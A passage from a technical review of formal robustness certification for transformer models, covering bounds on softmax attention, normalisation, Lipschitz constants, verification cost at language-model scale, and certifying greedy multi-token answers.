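| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3% | 12.9% |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1% | 1.2% |

The improvement is large with two classes, but almost nothing is certified with ten classes and a change of 0.03. With ten classes, the margin has to stay positive against each of the other nine.

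Gains were also smaller for a full transformer block. For these models, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi computed both CROWN's bound and their own for each rival class and kept the higher one. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, this raised the certified share of all test images from 5.6% to 14.0% for pixel changes of up to 0.02, but only from 45.6% to 48.4% for changes of up to 0.01. The model classified 70.8% of the unchanged images correctly. On a similar model for MNIST, the combined method took 1.13 seconds per image, versus 0.11 for CROWN alone. Sorting and checking the corners took an estimated 0.0002 seconds, and nearly all the remaining time went to computing the bounds that this step needs as input.

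In a separate test on synthetic score boxes, the exact method certified 18.0% of cases with four tokens, 5.3% with eight and 0.7% with sixteen. The logarithmic bounds of Wei and colleagues certified 12.8%, 2.3% and none. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's own version of GaLileo, whose code isn't public, came closer to the exact method, at 16.5%, 3.7% and 0.2%. With 32, 64 or 128 tokens, neither the exact method nor the logarithmic bounds certified anything. Loose bounds may not be the only reason, because many of these cases may have had little or no robustness to certify. The lowest margins attacks found averaged only about 0.07 with 32 tokens and 0.01 with 128.

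### Why intervals alone are not enough

No method that uses only the coefficients and independent score intervals can prove a lower bound above the exact minimum, because the bound must hold at every point in the box, including the corner where the minimum occurs. In the three-score example, no curve or plane could prove a lower bound above 0.426 from the same intervals.

CROWN and α-CROWN can do better because they use more information. They express the scores in terms of the network's input, which lets some errors cancel. On an attention block with a residual connection, α-CROWN certified 41.0% of images at a pixel change of 0.03, while Vertex-CROWN certified 33.7%. At 0.05, where the score intervals are wider, α-CROWN certified 6.7% and Vertex-CROWN certified 16.3%.

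Separate bounds on each score leave out, among other things, how the scores move together. Suppose a change to the query raises or lowers all three scores in the example by the same amount. Each score can still range from −1 to 1, but the weights all stay at 1/3 and the average stays at 1.333. The corner that gives 0.426 can't occur, because it requires one score to be 1 while the others are −1. Bounding the differences between scores, which are always zero here, would give the exact answer.

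Scores and values are also linked, because the key and the value at each position come from the same vector. Suppose one position has a score and a value of 0, and another has a score and a value both equal to t, with t between −1 and 1. When the second value is −1, its score is also −1 and its weight is only 0.269, so the weighted average never falls below −0.269. Using independent intervals for scores and values allows a value of −1 to have a weight of 0.731, which gives a lower bound of −0.731. In a small diagnostic test with one row of attention, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi attributed 0.157 of the remaining gap of 0.205 to ignoring this link and the other 0.048 to treating the scores as independent.

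*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) keeps scores and values linked. It treats each product of an attention weight and a change in a token's vector as a separate variable, and requires the matrix of these products to be positive semidefinite, a condition that every real input satisfies. When perturbations are small, halving them cuts the error to about a quarter, compared with half for independent intervals.

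Ataei tested this on each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The bounds were tighter than those of CROWN and α-CROWN on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. When each vector that a head reads could move by 0.2% of its length, every bound was within 10% of the range over which the head's output could move. At 1%, only 37% of the bounds were that close. A typical calculation for a head reading 13 positions took more than six minutes. Each result covers one head's output, not the model's answer.

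Ataei also proves that softmax isn't what makes the exact problem hard. Finding the worst case is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary in boxes, even with two tokens, but it is fast if the query is fixed. It is also fast if each token comes from a list, such as a list of synonyms. The algorithm tries each listed word at the query position. For each one, it tests whether the head's output can reach a trial value λ by checking whether

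Σ e^(s_j)(h_j − λ)

can reach zero, where h_j is the value at position j. Each position contributes one term, so the algorithm can choose the best word for each position separately, and every word keeps its own score and value. For a ten-word prompt with nine options per word, it needs fewer than 1,000 scores to cover all 3.5 billion prompts. This works directly only for heads in the first layer, because in later layers the vector at each position can depend on several words at once.

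## What do residual connections, layer normalisation and depth do to the bounds?

Every layer after the first reads the residual stream, which by then mixes information from several words. To carry bounds through a whole model, a verifier has to track the stream through each addition and normalisation, and errors from early layers affect all later layers.

### Residual additions

A residual block computes x + f(x), where x is the residual stream and f is an attention or feed-forward block. The addition is affine, so it adds no looseness to linear bounds if the verifier expresses both terms as functions of x.

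Suppose f(x) = −x/2 and x lies in [−1, 1]. The residual sum x + f(x) is x/2, so its true range is [−0.5, 0.5]. A verifier that tracks coefficients adds 1 and −1/2 and gets this range. Interval bound propagation adds [−1, 1] to [−0.5, 0.5] and gets [−1.5, 1.5], which is three times the true width. After 12 such blocks, the true values lie within about 0.00024 of zero, while interval bound propagation gives a range of about [−130, 130].

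Linear relaxation also works well when the branch is nonlinear. Suppose f(x) = −ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1]. The sum x + f(x) equals x for negative inputs and 0 for positive ones, so its range is [−1, 0]. The ReLU's upper line, (x + 1)/2, gives the sum a lower bound of (x − 1)/2, which is at least −1. The ReLU's lower line with slope 1 gives the sum an upper bound of x − x = 0. Both bounds are exact, whereas interval arithmetic gives [−2, 1].

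In backward substitution, the verifier copies its coefficients at a residual connection's sum, takes one copy through the branch, and adds the two copies where the paths rejoin. Residual convolutional networks therefore needed no new kind of relaxation. α,β-CROWN solved most of the competition instances that use them. Normalisation is also easier in convolutional networks, which commonly use batch normalisation. After training, this subtracts and divides by fixed numbers, so it is affine.

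In a transformer, the branch is harder to bound, and some methods lose the link between the stream and the branch's output. A verifier that works forwards might keep only a lower bound l and an upper bound h on the stream x, both linear functions of the changed words. If the branch outputs −x/2, the verifier bounds that output between −h/2 and −l/2, and the sum between l − h/2 and h − l/2. The gap between the sum's bounds is then 1.5 times h − l, although it could be half of h − l because the sum equals x/2.

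Vertex-CROWN also minimises the residual stream's own contribution separately from the attention output. CROWN keeps the linear dependence across the addition but bounds softmax less tightly, so Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi use the higher of the two lower bounds. For their Fashion-MNIST model, with pixel changes of up to 0.02, this raised the average lower bound on the margin from −7.8 with CROWN alone to −1.4.

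The position of the normalisation also affects the bounds. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) explains that the original transformer normalises after each addition, computing norm(x + f(x)), while the more common design today computes x + f(norm(x)). In the newer design, the residual stream runs from the embeddings to the last layer through additions alone, so a verifier can carry its coefficients along that path unchanged. In the original design, every block normalises the stream itself.

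### Dividing by the standard deviation

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides the resulting deviations by their standard deviation σ, and applies learned weights and shifts. To compute σ, the model squares the deviations, averages the squares, adds a small constant ε_s to prevent division by zero, and takes the square root.

In layer normalisation, subtracting the mean and applying the weights and shifts are affine steps. Between them, the verifier has to bound the squares, the root, the reciprocal 1/σ and the product of that reciprocal with each deviation. Shi and colleagues derived bounding lines for each of these functions.

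Most of the looseness comes from squaring the deviations. The linear lower bound on each square can't go below zero, because the next step takes a square root. If a deviation can be either positive or negative, the only line that is never negative and never above the square is the constant zero, so that entry adds nothing to the lower bound on the variance. When this happens to most entries, the lower bound on σ is close to zero and the upper bound on 1/σ is very large.

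For example, suppose the vector is (t, −t, 1 − t, t − 1), with t between −0.2 and 1.2. The mean is always zero. The standard deviation never falls below 0.5, because t and 1 − t can't both be near zero. But each entry's range includes zero, so the verifier uses zero as the lower bound on all four squares, and its lower bound on σ is √ε_s. With ε_s = 10⁻⁵, its upper bound on 1/σ is about 316, while the true value never exceeds 2.

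Some of the difficulty comes from layer normalisation itself, which magnifies small differences when a vector's entries are nearly equal. If the learned weights are all 1, it can stretch a small change by a factor of up to 1/√ε_s, again about 316 here. Even a verifier with perfect bounds would have to allow for this if the perturbation set contained a vector with nearly equal entries.

### Models with the variance removed

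Shi and colleagues left out the division by σ. Their models subtract the mean and apply the learned weights and shifts, so normalisation becomes affine. To measure the effect, they also trained one- and two-layer classifiers with standard layer normalisation. The nearest word that changes the label was 14 to 25 times as far away in the standard models, so the certified radii aren't directly comparable. The table therefore gives the average certified radius for one changed word as a share of that distance, using Euclidean distance.

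| Model | Accuracy: standard | Accuracy: no variance | Certified share: standard | Certified share: no variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, 1 layer | 91.7% | 91.5% | 0.13% | 48% |
| Yelp, 2 layers | 92.0% | 91.5% | 0.016% | 14% |
| SST, 1 layer | 83.0% | 83.2% | 0.082% | 69% |
| SST, 2 layers | 82.5% | 83.5% | 0.017% | 50% |

Removing the variance from layer normalisation raised the certified share by a factor of several hundred or more and changed accuracy by at most one point. Models with no normalisation had nearly the same certified shares as those without the variance, so the division is what loosens the bounds.

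The problem grows with depth because the original transformer has one normalisation after the embeddings and two in each layer, so a one-layer model has three and a 12-layer model would have 25. On Yelp, adding a second layer cut the average certified radius to about a third when the normalisation omitted the variance term, and to about a tenth when it was included.

Later work has kept this simplification. Liu and colleagues removed the variance from the normalisation in their models of one to six layers. They don't say how they treated normalisation in TinyBERT, the pre-trained model they verified. Its accuracy on SST was 80.9%, slightly below the 82.3 to 83.2% of the models trained from scratch. This is surprising for a pre-trained model, and a change to its normalisation could explain it.

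A certificate for a model whose layer normalisation omits the division by the standard deviation doesn't apply to the same model with standard normalisation, because the two compute different functions. A developer also can't just delete the division from a trained model, because the later layers were trained on vectors of a certain size. The accuracy comparison by Shi and colleagues covers only one- and two-layer classifiers, so it is weak evidence that a deep language model could do without the division.

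### RMS normalisation

Many current language models use a simpler operation called RMS normalisation. It skips the mean and divides each entry by the root mean square of the vector:

norm(x) = γ ⊙ x√d/|x|,

where |x| is the vector's length, γ is a vector of learned weights and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator here too.

RMS normalisation omits the mean subtraction, but this doesn't make verification much easier, because that step is affine and never caused any error, and the division remains. In the example above, the mean is always zero, so RMS normalisation gives the same outputs as layer normalisation, and a verifier that bounds each square separately gets the same upper bound of 316.

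However, the formula allows a better bound on the denominator. If x can be anywhere within a Euclidean distance r of x₀, its length is at least |x₀| − r. Suppose x₀ has 4,096 entries, all equal to 1 or −1, so its length is 64, and r is 6.4. The length of x is then at least 57.6, so the root mean square is at least 0.9. Bounding the squares one at a time would give a lower bound of zero, because any single entry could change sign. The same approach works for layer normalisation once the mean has been subtracted. It is less effective in later layers, where the set of possible vectors is no longer a ball and the verifier must enclose it in a larger ball.

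Castin and colleagues point out that RMS normalisation amounts to projecting each vector onto a sphere of radius 1, with the learned weights absorbed into the query, key and value matrices of the attention that follows. The inputs to attention then have a known maximum size, whatever happened in earlier layers. That maximum matters for the other classical way of proving robustness, which bounds how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

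### Lipschitz bounds

LipsLev handles character edits by dividing the margin by a product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, and the same approach works for distances between embeddings. Under Euclidean distance, the Lipschitz constant of a matrix is its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and the constant of ReLU is 1.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants can be far higher than the network's true constant, because different layers may stretch different directions. Suppose one matrix doubles the first entry of a vector and halves the second, and the next matrix does the reverse. Together they leave every vector unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the two constants is 4. Finding the exact constant is NP-hard even for fully connected networks.

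For attention, the difficulty is more basic. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A case with three tokens shows why. Let each token be a single number, with values 0, c and −c, and let the score between two tokens be their product. The token at 0 has a score of 0 with every token, so it attends to all three equally, and its output is their average, 0. If that token moves slightly above 0, its attention shifts towards c and away from −c. The rate at which its output changes is the variance of the three values plus 1/3, or

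2c²/3 + 1/3.

This is 1 for c = 1, 67 for c = 10 and 6,667 for c = 100. No single constant covers every c. Kim and colleagues proved the same for vectors of any length and for every p-norm, and found that adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't change this.

### Attention with bounded inputs

*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) treats the restriction to bounded inputs as minor, because a transformer has only finitely many possible inputs and they are therefore bounded. Kim and colleagues warned that, although a bounded input set guarantees a finite constant, the constant may be too large to be useful. They also warned that each later attention layer has its own input range, which depends on the weights of the layers before it. Normalisation solves this second problem by limiting the size of the vectors before every attention block.

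Castin and colleagues showed that if no input vector is longer than R, the constant is at most C√n for a sequence of n tokens, where C depends on R and the attention weights. The √n growth is the best possible for sequences that aren't too long. For very long sequences, a bound that doesn't depend on n is tighter. It has the form CR²e^(CR²), with a different C, and is about 220,000 when CR² is 10. They also constructed inputs for which the constant grows exponentially with R², so a better proof couldn't remove this growth. Similar bounds hold for attention in decoder-only models.

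For most inputs, attention is much less sensitive. Castin and colleagues show that when R is very large, the local constant, which measures how fast the output can change around one particular input, is at most C√n, where C does not depend on R. The only exceptions are configurations that a randomly chosen input would almost never match. The three-token example is an exception because its scores are exactly tied. Without ties, softmax on very large scores gives nearly all the weight to one position, and a small change hardly shifts that weight. A proof still has to cover the exceptions if the perturbation set contains them.

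Two recent reviews, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* and *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026), broadly agree that attention has finite local Lipschitz constants but usually no global one, and that the bounds grow with the length of the sequence and the size of its vectors.

### How bounds compound with depth

Suppose the branch f in a residual block x + f(x) has Lipschitz constant L. If two inputs are a distance δ apart, the outputs differ by at most δ from the skip connection plus Lδ from the branch. The block therefore has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 + L, and N such blocks in sequence have a constant of at most (1 + L)^N. A 32-layer transformer has 64 residual blocks, two per layer, so the bound for these blocks is (1 + L)^64.

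| Constant of each branch | 6 blocks (3 layers) | 24 blocks (12 layers) | 64 blocks (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.06 | 1.27 | 1.89 |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 9.8 | 446 |
| 1 | 64 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |

If each branch has a constant of L = 1, the bound for 64 blocks is 2⁶⁴. If this were the margin's constant, a margin of 10 would certify only changes smaller than about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, far below the rounding error of ordinary computer arithmetic. To keep the bound under 3 for 64 blocks, every branch would need a constant of about 1/64. Designers can limit these constants in advance. Kim and colleagues describe earlier residual convolutional networks that kept each branch's constant below 1 by rescaling the convolutions, and propose a form of attention that allows the same approach in transformers.

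The bound of 2⁶⁴ is correct, and a network reaches it if every branch returns its input unchanged, because each of the 64 blocks then doubles every difference in the stream. But the calculation, much like interval addition, uses only the size of the branch's response, not its direction. With f(x) = −x/2, the bound per block is 1.5 and the true constant is 0.5. Over 64 blocks, the bound grows to about 1.9 × 10¹¹, while the network shrinks differences to about 5 × 10⁻²⁰ of their original size.

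A model's final normalisation also shows how uninformative such a bound can be. If the last vector has 4,096 entries and the learned weights are 1, RMS normalisation limits its length to 64, so the final vectors for any two prompts are at most 128 apart. A bound based on 2⁶⁴ allows far larger differences than that, even for inputs a tiny distance apart.

Measurements of attention also give lower values than the worst case. Castin and colleagues computed local constants for attention in BERT and GPT-2 on extracts of real text and found that they grew roughly as n^(1/4), not √n. At that rate, lengthening a text from 16 to 256 tokens roughly doubles the constant, while the worst-case bound quadruples. They also constructed inputs whose constants grew as √n, but these were vectors chosen for the attention layer and needn't correspond to any real text. Measurements on sample texts can't serve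 as a certificate, because a proof needs the largest local constant anywhere in the perturbation set.

These measurements concern individual attention layers as texts get longer, so they don't show the effect of adding layers to a whole model. The closest thing to a measured comparison of depths comes from Shi and colleagues' Yelp models. The certified radii shrank with each added layer, while the distance to the nearest word that changed the label stayed about the same.

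Linear relaxation avoids some of this compounding because it lets errors cancel, but the planes that bound products inside attention get looser as the ranges widen, so wide ranges grow faster than narrow ones. As a rough model, suppose each block increases the width of a range from w to w + w². A range that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.6 after 10 blocks, 2.0 after 12 and 1,625 after 15. One that starts at 0.01 is still below 0.012 after 15 blocks. A verifier can therefore often prove something about a deeper model by starting with a smaller perturbation set, though that set may be too small to contain any synonyms.

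## What separates the transformers verified so far from deployed language models?

The largest transformers whose final outputs have been certified are small classifiers of short texts and small images. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published proof that a pre-trained decoder-only language model predicts the same next token for every input in a perturbation set. The closest result is for GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, but part of the error bound in that result is an estimate.

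### The largest certified models

The table lists the largest or most demanding cases in which a method based on bounds has produced a result. The parameter counts are estimates from the layer sizes and exclude the embedding tables. The vision transformer comes from *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities*, which introduced GenBaB.

| Model | Source or tool | Layers | Parameters | Tokens | Allowed change | Certified | Time per case |
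|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, next token | *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | 12 | 85 million | 8 | every embedding entry, by 0.002 | 40%, partly estimated | 18 s |
| Encoder for SST | Liu and colleagues | 6 | 9 million | not stated | one word's embedding | radius only | 974 s |
| TinyBERT for SST | Liu and colleagues | 4 | 5 million | not stated | one word's embedding | radius only | 281 s |
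| BERT-tiny for SST-2 | α-CROWN | 2 | 0.4 million | 8 | every embedding entry, by 0.002 | 80% | 11–12 s |
| Vision transformer for CIFAR-10 | GenBaB | 2 | not stated | not stated | every pixel, by 1/255 | 65 of 72 | up to 300 s |
| Classifier for the digits 0 and 1 | Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | 1 | not stated | 49 | every pixel, by 0.03 | 92.5% | not stated |

DeepT also produced certified radii for twelve-layer classifiers in tests by Zhang and colleagues. The BERT-tiny figure is for a modified version of the model, in which *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* replaced the activation function with a slightly different one so that α-CROWN could run.

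The GPT-2 result shows that a large vocabulary makes certification harder. A sentiment classifier with two labels has one alternative to the expected answer, while GPT-2 has 50,256. The method certified 45 of 50 samples when it compared the expected token only with the other tokens among the 20 most likely, but only 20 of 50 when it also included the remaining tokens using a coarser bound. The allowed changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are also tiny, at 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token according to the paper, so the certificate covers no actual change of wording.

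The larger problem is that the method only estimates the error of its linear approximation, using 30 sample points and then doubling the estimate for safety. The paper calls its results sound because a larger, provable bound on the error also exists, but a certificate is a proof only if the verifier uses that bound. On a four-layer test model, the provable bound was at least 75 times as large as the estimate. Few of the GPT-2 certificates would be likely to hold if their error terms grew that much. A search for counterexamples found none in 450 checks on BERT-tiny and GPT-2, which is good evidence, though not proof, that the estimates are reasonable.

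Other results at this scale are narrower. For GPT-2 medium, with 355 million parameters, the same method certified only which token an attention head in the second layer attends to most. It succeeded in 41.1% of cases, although up to 90.9% might be stable, judging by attacks. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyses GPT-2 and other open-weight models one block at a time, taking a median of about 1.4 minutes per sample and block. Ataei's bounds for GPT-2 cover single attention heads.

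*Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) studies guardrail classifiers for detecting harmful prompts, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For GPT-2, the verifier found counterexamples inside the boxes it was meant to certify. The 80% figure for Llama-3.1-8B is a probability under a fitted distribution of harmful inputs, so it isn't a guarantee for every input in a set. *BEAVER* (2025) gives sound bounds on the probability that a model's response has a given property, but each bound covers a single prompt. According to its introduction, researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible at their scale.

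### How the cost grows

Doubling the number of tokens in a prompt roughly quadruples the number of attention scores, and each score is a sum of products that the verifier has to bound. A larger width adds products to each score and coefficients to each bound. The number of bounds grows with depth, and with full backward substitution the amount of computation grows with the square of the depth.

A decoder-only model with 20 layers, a width of 2,048 and 16 heads per layer has about a billion parameters, not counting embeddings. On a 1,000-token prompt, each layer computes about 8 million attention scores. Computing these scores and averaging the values takes about 2 billion products per layer, nearly 4,000 times as many as in Shi and colleagues' main models.

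The following is an estimate of the memory that linear bounds would need for one layer of this model. Each quantity has a lower and an upper bound, and each bound has one four-byte coefficient for every input entry that can change.

| Quantities bounded | First token changes | All 1,000 tokens change |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 34 GB | 34 TB |
| Attention scores | 131 GB | 131 TB |

Early positions need fewer coefficients in a decoder-only model, which would reduce the figures in the right-hand column by a third to a half. The model's weights take about 2 GB at two bytes each. Bounds for one changed token would therefore fit on one or a few large processors, while bounds for a fully reworded prompt would need hundreds. A verifier can save memory by computing bounds in batches, but it then has to repeat some of the work.

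A running time can be estimated from the cost formula in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. For L layers, S tokens, width d and feed-forward width d_ff, the cost is proportional to

L(S²dr² + S·d·d_ff·r),

where r is the number of directions of change that the verifier tracks exactly. The GPT-2 small experiments tracked 128 directions out of 6,144, or 2.1%, and took about 18 seconds per sample. With r still at 128, the formula gives about four days for the billion-parameter model. But the 1,000-token prompt has about 2 million directions, so tracking 128 of them would cover only 0.006%. Tracking 2.1% would mean about 43,000 directions, and the estimate rises to roughly 1,100 years.

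Even these figures may be too low. The formula predicts that moving from GPT-2 small's width to GPT-2 medium's less than doubles the computation per layer, but in the experiments, the time to check attention in the second layer rose from about 22 seconds to about 2,700. Even on a faster computer, the verifier might still return "unknown" because bounds loosen with depth.

### Parts the verified encoders lack

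Current decoder-only models differ from the verified encoders in more than size. Most of the differences are easy to include in a proof, but expert routing makes the model's output discontinuous.

**Causal masking** prevents each position from attending to later ones. It sets the same attention weights to zero for every prompt, so it needs no relaxation and creates no discontinuity. It also reduces the verifier's work. If only the 15th token of a 20-token prompt can change, the first 14 positions keep exactly the same vectors in every layer, whereas in an encoder all 20 positions can vary after one layer. This saving disappears if the first token can change. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* uses causal masking to limit word replacements to the text before the position it studies.

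**Rotary positions** encode a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle proportional to that position. For a token at a known position, the rotation is multiplication by a fixed matrix, a continuous function that linear bounds handle exactly. Interval bounds lose some precision because the rotated box no longer lines up with the axes, so the verifier must enclose it in a larger box.

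Rotary positions also make some insertions easier to handle, because position affects the score between two tokens only through the distance between them. If someone adds "Please" at the front, the original words stay the same distance apart, so the scores between them in the first layer don't change. The new word still receives some of the attention, which changes the attention weights and all the later layers. An insertion in the middle also changes the distances between words on either side of it.

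**Gated activations** replace the ReLU in the feed-forward block. A common version computes SiLU(a)·b, where a and b are different affine functions of the same vector and SiLU(a) is a multiplied by its sigmoid. This function is smooth, and sound relaxations exist for both SiLU and the product. However, the feed-forward block now also contains products of input-dependent terms, which make attention hard to bound.

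LSTMs, which are recurrent networks, contain similar products, and results for them are modest. GenBaB verified 20 of 100 hard image instances for an LSTM with 32 hidden units and 14 of 100 for one with 64. Without splitting, the same bounds verified 16 and 9, respectively.

**Expert routing** divides a feed-forward block into many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and runs only the highest-scoring few. Suppose a router chooses one of two experts, whose outputs are 1 and −1, and multiplies the chosen expert's output by its softmax weight. When the two scores are almost equal, that weight is about 0.5, so a tiny change in the scores can switch the chosen expert and move the output from about 0.5 to about −0.5.

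Because of this discontinuity, the block has no finite Lipschitz constant. If the perturbation set includes a tie, the output bounds must span the jump, however small the set is. A verifier can still be sound if it treats the choice of experts as fixed only when bounds on the router's scores show that the same experts win throughout the set. Otherwise it has to cover every choice that the bounds allow. A router that picks 8 of 128 experts has about 1.4 trillion possible choices for each token in each layer, although the scores will usually rule out most of them. None of the certificates in the table covers a model with routing.

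**Quantised weights** are rounded to a small set of values, for example with 4 or 8 bits each. They are still constants, so they need no relaxation and add no discontinuity in the input. But rounding changes the function the model computes, so a certificate for the original model doesn't apply to the quantised one, and the verifier has to check the version that will run.

Some systems also round the activations, the numbers passed between layers. Rounding turns a smooth function into one with many small jumps. If the step size is s, an activation x within the representable range rounds to a value between x − s/2 and x + s/2, which gives two valid parallel linear bounds. The error is small at first but can grow through the remaining layers. Systems that choose s from the largest activation also divide by a quantity that depends on the prompt.

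### Branch and bound on attention

Splitting a problem into cases made exact verification practical for many ReLU networks, and it may also make up for loose bounds in transformers. GenBaB, the most general attempt at this, can split the range of any intermediate value that enters a nonlinear operation. Its linear bounds already use adjustable blends of the two planes around each product.

Testing every possible split would take too long, so GenBaB estimates how much each one would help by reusing linear bounds it has already stored. In GenBaB, a split changes only the bounds on the operations that directly use the split value, so the estimate recomputes only those bounds. It reuses the stored coefficients between these operations and the output, along with stored bounds that express each intermediate value directly in terms of the network's input.

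Its evaluation used four small vision transformers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images, with a limit of 300 seconds per instance. The models were trained on adversarial examples because ordinary training usually leaves models too fragile to verify at this perturbation size. The evaluation excluded instances that basic CROWN could already prove and those for which an attack succeeded. The table shows how many of the remaining instances each method verified.

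| Layers, heads | Instances | DeepT | No splitting | Splitting ReLU units only | Splitting any operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3 | 67 | 0 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| 1, 6 | 92 | 1 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
| 2, 3 | 72 | 0 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| 2, 6 | 69 | 1 | 7 | 55 | 56 |

Branch and bound works on these models, but almost all of the gain comes from splitting ReLU units. Allowing splits in attention and other nonlinear operations verifies only one or two more instances per model. One likely reason is that a single split affects few of the products in attention. For instance, splitting one entry of a query narrows the range of only the products that contain it. Products also stay nonlinear after a split, whereas ReLU units become linear.

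Current language models generally don't use ReLU, so these gains may not carry over. GenBaB's results for feed-forward networks with GELU, the smooth activation function in GPT-2, give some indication of whether they will. With four layers of 100 units, splitting raised the number of verified instances from 44 to 82 out of 100, but with 500 units per layer, it rose only from 27 to 39.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi tested branch and bound on attention blocks with only four tokens, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 600 seconds. It certified 12 of 24 cases with vectors of 16 entries, taking 268 seconds on average. With 32 entries and a smaller perturbation, it certified 7 of 24, taking 395 seconds on average, and left 15 undecided. Their exact bound on the softmax average certified more of the same cases without any splitting, 15 and 12 respectively, in under 0.05 seconds each.

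### What can be decided in principle

Verifying a ReLU network is NP-hard, but an algorithm can always reach an answer eventually. For transformers, whether such an algorithm exists depends on the assumptions. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether an encoder accepts at least one input. Checking whether some prompt produces a negative margin is a problem of this kind.

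The problem is undecidable for encoders as theorists commonly define them, with exact arithmetic and no limit on input length, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every such encoder. This is because such an encoder can check whether a text describes a solution to a certain type of tiling puzzle, and no algorithm can decide in general whether such a puzzle has a solution.

Real models use numbers with a fixed number of bits. Sälzer and colleagues showed that verification then becomes decidable, because limited precision also limits what attention can distinguish. But some versions of the problem are still NEXPTIME-hard, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. This is stronger than NP-hardness, which rules out such algorithms only if P and NP are different, as most researchers believe.

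Neither result rules out certifying a reworded prompt. A synonym list or a set of templates with a maximum length contains finitely many prompts, so the undecidability result doesn't apply to it. In practice, certification is difficult because there are so many prompts.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) shows that a verifier that can run the model but can't inspect its weights has to test every input in the worst case. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 10^47 sequences of ten tokens. The paper concludes that practical verification needs input sets with a structure that a program can reason about without listing every member. The methods in the table above avoid testing every input in another way, by using the model's weights.

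### Exact proofs and rounded computation

Most of the proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but rounding can affect both the verifier's calculations and the model it certifies.

A verifier can guard against rounding errors in its own calculation by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This safe rounding is slower, and researchers often use ordinary arithmetic instead. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi used ordinary arithmetic for their main results, but also wrote a high-precision version of their softmax step with safe rounding. They checked the certified margins for 500 clothing images and found none between 0 and 0.0001, where rounding is most likely to change a result. This makes it unlikely that rounding changed a result, but it doesn't bound the rounding error in the rest of the verifier.

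The model's own rounding can be much larger. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 20, the numbers it can represent are 0.125 apart. Suppose a verifier proves that the logit for A is always at least 0.05 above the logit for B. If the exact logits are 20.04 and 19.99 and the model rounds both to bfloat16, they become 20, so the deployed model has a tie even though the proof is correct for the exact function.

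*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies a GPT-2-scale component specially constructed to close quotation marks. Its proofs use exact fractions. It compares the exact version with a 32-bit implementation, but states that these checks don't prove that every hardware calculation gives identical bits.

The order of additions also matters. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, because 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Servers batch requests from many users, and the batch size can change how the software divides up a long sum. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits depending on how busy the server is.

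Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) measured the effect in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. They sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, 1,000 times with random sampling turned off, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The researchers then replaced the main operations with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, which made all 1,000 responses identical but slowed the model.

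Without such a change, the served model isn't a function of the prompt alone, so the definition f(x) = f(x′) doesn't strictly apply even when x and x′ are the same. A certificate could allow for this by requiring every margin to exceed the largest difference that rounding can cause. That would take a proven bound on rounding errors through the whole model, and these errors can compound from layer to layer just as changes to the prompt do. Expert routing makes the bound harder to obtain, because a rounding difference near a tie can select a different expert and change the output by much more than the original error.

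## Does a guarantee for one token extend to a whole generated answer?

A certificate for the first token covers the whole answer only if the answer is one token long. For longer answers, the property a verifier must prove depends on whether the model picks its tokens greedily or at random.

### Greedy decoding

Under greedy decoding, consistency of the whole text reduces exactly to consistency of each token. Let y = y₁y₂…y_T be the model's answer to the original prompt x, where y_T is the marker that ends the answer. A changed prompt x′ produces the same answer if and only if, at every step t from 1 to T,

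the top token after x′ followed by y₁…y_{t−1} is y_t.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the condition holds at every step. At step 1 the model's input is x′ alone, so it outputs the top next token, which is y₁. If it has output y₁…y_{t−1} before step t, its input is x′ followed by those tokens, so it outputs y_t. It therefore outputs all of y. Conversely, if the model answers x′ with y, its input at each step t is x′ followed by y₁…y_{t−1} and it chooses y_t, so the condition holds at that step. The proof assumes a fixed rule for breaking ties and logits that depend only on the model's input.

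A T-token answer thus needs T margin certificates, one per step, and each must hold for every x′ in S(x). At step t, the tokens y₁…y_{t−1} are known exactly, so their embeddings need no box. Their internal states still vary, because these positions attend to the changed prompt from the first attention layer onwards. If an edit changes the prompt's length, the generated tokens also move to new positions.

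Verifying all T tokens of an answer y takes less computation than solving T separate problems, because causal masking prevents later tokens from affecting earlier positions. A verifier can therefore append y to the prompt, bound the network once, and compute all T margins from those bounds. With GPT-2's vocabulary, a 100-token answer still requires about 5 million comparisons between logits.

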